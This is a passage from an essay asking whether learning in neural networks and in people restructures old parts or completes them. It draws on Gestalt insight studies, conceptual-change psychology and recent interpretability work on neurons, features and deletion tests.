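The best reply to the argument is that completion can cause restructuring. In the ring, deleting the shortcut restores every distance, so adding it was completion, even though this changed many relations. But suppose one of the original links then fades because the shortcut has made it less useful. Deleting the shortcut now leaves a chain of 20 concepts, with an average path of 7 steps instead of the ring's original 5.26, so the fading of that link was restructuring. A researcher can separate the two changes by saving one checkpoint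 just after the shortcut forms and another after the rest of the network has adjusted.

The evidence from people only partly supports this order of events. In a second experiment by Durso and colleagues, ten people repeatedly rated the two pairs of terms that only the solvers' graph had linked, "surprise" with "remedy" and "relieved" with "thank you". Eight of the ten rated these pairs as more related at least ten minutes before they solved the riddle, so the gradual rise in the average rating did not come only from people changing their ratings suddenly at different times. These links therefore began to form early, but the researchers did not remeasure the rest of the graph, so they could not show that the links caused the reorganization.

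Supplying the missing piece did not have the expected effect either. Six other people worked on the riddle for ten minutes and then heard the solution. Their graph correlated 0.38 with the graph of people who had failed and only 0.13 with the solvers' graph. In the study by Bieth and colleagues, however, hearing a solution brought the relevant words closer together. Perhaps a supplied link changes its immediate surroundings first, and the rest of the network adjusts only if the person goes on to use the link.

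### One change at several levels

Whether old parts kept their roles depends on what counts as a part. A part could be a step in a procedure, an attention head or a single weight. In the John and Mary task, some heads changed but the steps stayed the same. In the character-labeling networks, the strategy changed, although many of the same heads could have been used in both the old and new strategies. This leads to the argument that if there is no reason to prefer one level of description over the others, there is no fact about whether the network itself restructured.

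The problem predates research on transformers. In *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, Dietterich built on Allen Newell's idea of the knowledge level, which describes a system by its knowledge and goals and leaves out how it stores or computes anything. Dietterich separated programs whose knowledge-level description changes as they learn from programs that only become more efficient.

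For example, a program might calculate 7 × 8 by adding 7 eight times, then store the result and look it up from then on. Its answer is 56 both times, so it has learned nothing at the knowledge level, but its procedure has changed from adding to looking up.

Whether a network reorganized can depend on the level of description without being arbitrary. Suppose a bakery replaces all its staff but keeps every job the same, or gives its existing staff new jobs. "Did the bakery reorganize?" is ambiguous, but "Did the jobs change?" and "Did the people change jobs?" both have definite answers. The right level also depends on why someone is asking. Someone who wants to know why a network generalizes needs to know the steps of its procedure, while someone who plans to disable a behavior needs to know which heads or neurons now produce it.

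The levels also constrain each other, so researchers can use findings at one level to decide what to look for at another. If a procedure gains a step while every old head keeps exactly the same job, some other part of the network must carry out the new step.

The reply concedes that "the network restructured" is an incomplete claim. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, argues that the more basic problem is that researchers have no clear account of what a circuit is. The essay suggests working backwards from components that training selects together, on the idea that the parts of a circuit "live together, die together". In modular addition, this might pick out the clock circuit and the memory as two units, since one grew while the other faded. The essay presents this synthesis as incomplete, but the approach would let the history of training set the level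 instead of the researcher's preferences.

### Which features already existed

The last argument concerns features:

1. To decide whether old features survived, a researcher needs a list of them.
2. The same activity usually fits several lists.
3. The deletion test can give different verdicts for different lists.
4. Nothing in the network makes one list the right one.

To see the problem, suppose a network represents every animal as (1, 0) before a jump, and afterwards represents cats as (1, 0.5) and dogs as (1, −0.5).

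| List of features after the jump | What is new | What remains if a researcher deletes it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Animal" = (1, 0) and "cat or dog" = (0, 1) | "Cat or dog" | (1, 0) for every animal, as before | Completion |
| "Cat" = (1, 0.5) and "dog" = (1, −0.5) | Both features | Nothing | Restructuring |

The activity is identical in both rows. A sparse autoencoder would tend to learn the second list, because each animal then needs only one active feature instead of two. A researcher who relied on that dictionary might therefore report that the network had replaced its concept of an animal, even though a linear readout could still recover that concept perfectly.

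#### Growth under a cost

One way to choose between lists is to charge for each new feature. Amornbunchornvej (2025), in *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry*, treats a learner's concepts as a space *S* and each experience *u* as a point that may lie partly outside it. In its simplest form, the total cost is:

L(S) = Σ ‖u − Π_S u‖² + λ dim(S)

Π_S u is the part of the experience that the concepts can express, so the sum measures the error from the part they can't express. dim(S) is the number of dimensions, and λ is the penalty for each one. The learner should add a dimension only if it reduces the error by more than λ.

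In one of the paper's examples, the learner can represent only the first coordinate and meets the experiences (3, 4) and (1, 2). It misses the second coordinates, 4 and 2, so the squared error is 16 + 4 = 20. Adding the second coordinate removes all of this error and is worthwhile if λ is less than 20. Adding a direction in which the learner makes no error is never worthwhile. In the animal example, 100 animals would each contribute 0.25 to the error, so the learner should add the second dimension if λ is less than 25.

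This rule determines when to add a dimension, but it cannot settle the dispute over cats and dogs, because the two lists of features span the same plane and so have the same error and number of dimensions. The framework also builds in completion, because it allows only extensions that keep the whole old space and thus everything the learner could already express. To include restructuring, the theory would have to let a learner drop old dimensions that no longer reduce error enough to justify keeping them.

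#### Neurons as natural units

Another reply is that something in the network does favor one list. In most networks, each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input. Rotating the hidden activity would mix these inputs, so researchers can't rotate it freely and keep the same output, as they could in a linear network. The neurons are therefore a natural set of directions for the network's calculations.

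For years, most researchers doubted that these directions were also natural for people studying the network. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated features together.

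*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata retrained Inception v1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions of the network, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, and in larger ones it differentiated into neurons for specific cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detected a V shape common to both.

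A neuron pole is one sign of a neuron's activity, positive or negative. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

Other recent work supports using neurons, though it measures different things. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons provide as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do, and used neurons to trace circuits. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that neurons added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

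If neurons are natural units, researchers can compare the same neuron at two checkpoints without first choosing a dictionary. This removes much of the freedom in how to describe the change in the animal example. If the two numbers there are the activities of two neurons, one neuron still represents "animal" and the other has come to represent "cat" when positive and "dog" when negative, so the change is completion.

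But natural units do not determine what counts as one feature. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this expansion to related inputs recursive generalization. One could say that the neuron extended its original feature or that it came to encode a different one. Cammarata also notes that the 90 percent figure depends on the threshold below which activations are ignored and on what counts as "one thing".

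A neuron that Shone and Dunlap found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raises the same problem. It adds the name "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when the text is a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two unrelated roles if we classify it by what activates it, but only one if we classify it by what it adds. If fine-tuning taught the model a fact about another John through this neuron, the neuron would have gained a new feature by the first criterion but kept its existing role by the second.

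The case for neurons also has critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models. Even if most neurons can be interpreted individually, the list of relevant ones may be very long. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their loss within 2.9 percent of normal. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, so a "last part" in such a model will rarely be one neuron.

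These results weaken the claim that every list of features is equally good, but they don't yet give researchers a rule for deciding when a neuron has changed its feature.

### Whether a part's function depends on the whole

The four arguments mostly concern how to describe a change. The Gestalt psychologists also claimed that the function of a part depends on the whole it belongs to, and this is the most promising claim to carry over to networks.

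The weaker version of this claim is that a part's contribution depends on the other parts. For example, the label-copying layer did the same job for both in-context learning and the hybrid strategy, and only its contribution to the strategy changed. Selz could have accepted this version, since the same piece of knowledge can fill gaps in different schemas.

The stronger version holds that the whole also determines what the part does. The best candidates are heads that change role, such as the induction head in OLMoE that came to attend to earlier copies of the current token. But training changed both that head's own weights and the rest of the network, so its new role alone does not show that the whole was responsible. A researcher could separate the two effects by swapping the head between an early and a late checkpoint and observing what it attends to.

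| Head's weights | Rest of the network | If the head's own weights determine its job | If the rest determines its job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Early | Induction | Induction |
| Late | Late | Duplicate-token | Duplicate-token |
| Early | Late | Induction | Duplicate-token |
| Late | Early | Duplicate-token | Induction |

The last two rows are the informative ones. If the exchanged head did neither job, its weights and the rest of the network probably had to fit each other. This would also count against a theory of fixed parts, but the cause could be trivial, such as a rotation of the directions in which earlier components write.

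Researchers can look for the same dependence within one finished model by studying its individual neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) define a neuron by its computational role, meaning which components drive it and how later components use its output. They grouped the roles of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B into modes and found that most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some had several, such as a neuron for "Colorado" with a rare mode for "tornado".

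So a typical neuron's role seems fairly stable from one text to the next, which is evidence against a strong version of the claim for most neurons. This is weaker evidence about training, because the rest of the network changes far more during training than between two prompts.

The Gestalt claim can also fail for a whole circuit. It holds for heads that work in series, but not for heads whose contributions simply add up. Researchers can test the claim in each circuit by removing the heads separately and together.

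Some readers of Gestalt theory want more than this, namely that insights be wholes with emergent properties. Stadler (2019), in *The emergence of insight in problem solving*, notes that the classical Gestalt writings contain little about whether they are. In an artificial network, anyone with the weights and the input can calculate every activation, so the behavior of the whole follows from its parts and their connections. That behavior may still be impossible to predict from the parts taken one at a time, and the mechanistic version of the claim needs only this weaker kind of emergence.

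### What the mechanistic version leaves out

Gestalt psychologists described insight as something a person experiences. Vitello and Salvi, in *Gestalt's Perspective on Insight*, compare it to suddenly recognizing an ambiguous figure, with an "aha" as its sign. None of the tests on networks measures such a feeling, but this may matter little for determining what changed inside the network. The people who were told the solution by Durso and colleagues also reported an aha, yet their graph remained closer to that of the people who had failed.

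Ormerod and Ross go further and argue that the focus on the feeling has drawn research away from its original aim of explaining how people solve difficult problems. Lee (2015), in *Support for Gestalt Versus Business-as-Usual Theories of Insight Depends on Operational Definition*, reports that whether the evidence favors the Gestalt view depends on how researchers define insight.

Good form is harder to dismiss. The Gestalt psychologists thought that perception tends toward the simplest and most regular organization the situation allows, and that a good solution has the same quality. The closest equivalent in a network is a tendency to learn efficient circuits. But when a network has only a few sums to learn, the efficient circuit is one that memorizes each answer separately, and the Gestalt psychologists would not have called that good form.

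A mechanistic account's largest omission is the solver's grasp of why the solution works. Max Wertheimer's best-known example is the area of a parallelogram. One student learns to multiply the base by the height, while another sees that the triangle sticking out on one side fits the gap on the other. Both give the right answer, but the second can explain the rule and adapt it to unfamiliar shapes. A mechanistic analysis can show that a network uses the regularity that makes a method work, but that does not mean the network represents the regularity as the reason the method works.

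Researchers can at least test whether a solution transfers to new problems. Bieth and colleagues gave participants a second riddle with the same hidden pattern as the first. In both riddles, for example, a person's threatening behavior might turn out to be helpful. They found initial evidence that changes in how people related the words of the first riddle were associated with success on the second. But participants had already heard the first solution, and they could have succeeded on the second riddle by applying a useful schema without any further understanding of why it works.

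### Accretion, enrichment and conceptual change

Psychologists of learning later made similar distinctions and ran into some of the same difficulties. Rumelhart and Norman (1976, published 1978) distinguished three modes of learning in *Accretion, Tuning and Restructuring*. They thought of knowledge as a set of schemas, structures that people use to interpret new information. Susan Carey, who studies how children's concepts develop, contrasted enrichment, which adds beliefs to existing concepts, with conceptual change, in which the concepts themselves change.

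| Older term | Meaning | Nearest term for networks | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accretion | Adding knowledge to existing schemas | Completion | Most new facts bring no new ability |
| Tuning | Adjusting schemas through practice | Completion by an opened gate, in some cases | Often no part is new |
| Restructuring | Forming new schemas | Either | The old schemas may keep working |
| Enrichment | Adding beliefs to existing concepts | Completion | It concerns beliefs, not components |
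| Conceptual change | Changing the concepts themselves | Restructuring | It need not change every component |

Rumelhart and Norman's scheme covers some changes that don't fit well as either restructuring or completion. In the dot-sorting network, for example, training weakened the motion pathway without giving it a new role, which is close to what they call tuning. But their category of restructuring is broader than the network definition. It includes cases where a person forms a new schema and keeps the old one, a change that would pass the deletion test for completion.

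According to *Modes of Learning (D. Rumelhart & D. Norman)*, a summary of the theory, restructuring is rarer than accretion, takes considerable effort and may correspond to a plateau in performance. Performance also plateaus before grokking, but a plateau is as weak a sign of restructuring as a jump is, because a plateau can occur while a network slowly learns where to attend.

Carey's examples show why the line is hard to draw. Carey (1988), in *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults*, reports that four- and five-year-olds typically do not realize that all animals have babies. If they have the adult concept of an animal and lack only this fact, learning it would be enrichment. Carey argues instead that reproduction is not a core property of their concept of an animal, and that their concept of a baby is not tied to the young of each species. On this account, learning the adult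 view would change both concepts together.

Supplying a fact could help decide between these explanations, much as a transplant does in a network. If a child lacks only that fact, hearing it should let the child answer related questions. Carey (2000), in *Science Education as Conceptual Change*, argues that this often fails to happen in science lessons, because the main barrier is an alternative framework that students already have and that the new material does not fit. Similarly, a stage that reads positions off a line is useless to a network that still uses arbitrary labels.

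In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011), Carey argues that development includes episodes of qualitative change. One proposed mechanism is bootstrapping, in which a learner first acquires a structure of symbols, such as the list of counting words, and only later gives them their full meaning. Margolis and Laurence (2011) reply that people can also learn new basic concepts in other ways, and that bootstrapping is not a single process. So even if Carey is right that qualitative change occurs, the change alone does not show which process produced it.

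Critics also questioned the units of conceptual change. diSessa and Sherin (1998), in *What changes in Conceptual Change*, started from Carey's contrast, then argued against the standard model behind it. diSessa (2002), in *Why "Conceptual Ecology" is a Good Idea*, complained that most research on conceptual change says too little about which mental entities change. diSessa proposed that a concept involves many different kinds of knowledge, which learning organizes and reorganizes. This is close to the argument about existing features, except that researchers can record every neuron of a network at every checkpoint, while they have to infer a child's concepts from a few answers.

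### Three positions on the distinction

One argument that the distinction survives intact is that the two imagined networks respond differently to the deletion test, whatever we call the difference. The recent work on neurons strengthens this argument because it leaves fewer reasonable ways to divide a network into parts. But real changes seldom fit neatly into one category, and a neuron that grows from "iy" to "do it yourself" has no obvious place in either.

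A more cautious position is that the distinction survives only relative to a level of description and a set of features. A network can keep its procedure while replacing its heads, just as a passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, both measurable. This explains why studies of the same kind of fine-tuning can reach opposite conclusions without either being wrong. However, a researcher could try several levels and report only the one with the most interesting result. Choosing the level and the features before running the tests would prevent this.

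The most radical position is to drop both terms and report measurements instead. One could report the share of the earlier performance that returns after deleting the new part. If chance counts as zero, this share is 100 percent for the disconnected network and 0 percent for the recoded one. In the verb-agreement model that Yao and colleagues studied, removing the new head at the end of training left 36 percent of the early preference for the right verb. Such a measurement is more informative than a choice between two labels, and it can describe mixed cases.

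The measurements still require a researcher to decide which head is the new part, which task represents the earlier system and which checkpoint to compare it with, so dropping the terms doesn't avoid the arguments about levels and features. The cautious position has the most support at present, and a recovery score is a good way to state its conclusions if the researcher reports the level, the features and the checkpoints with the score.
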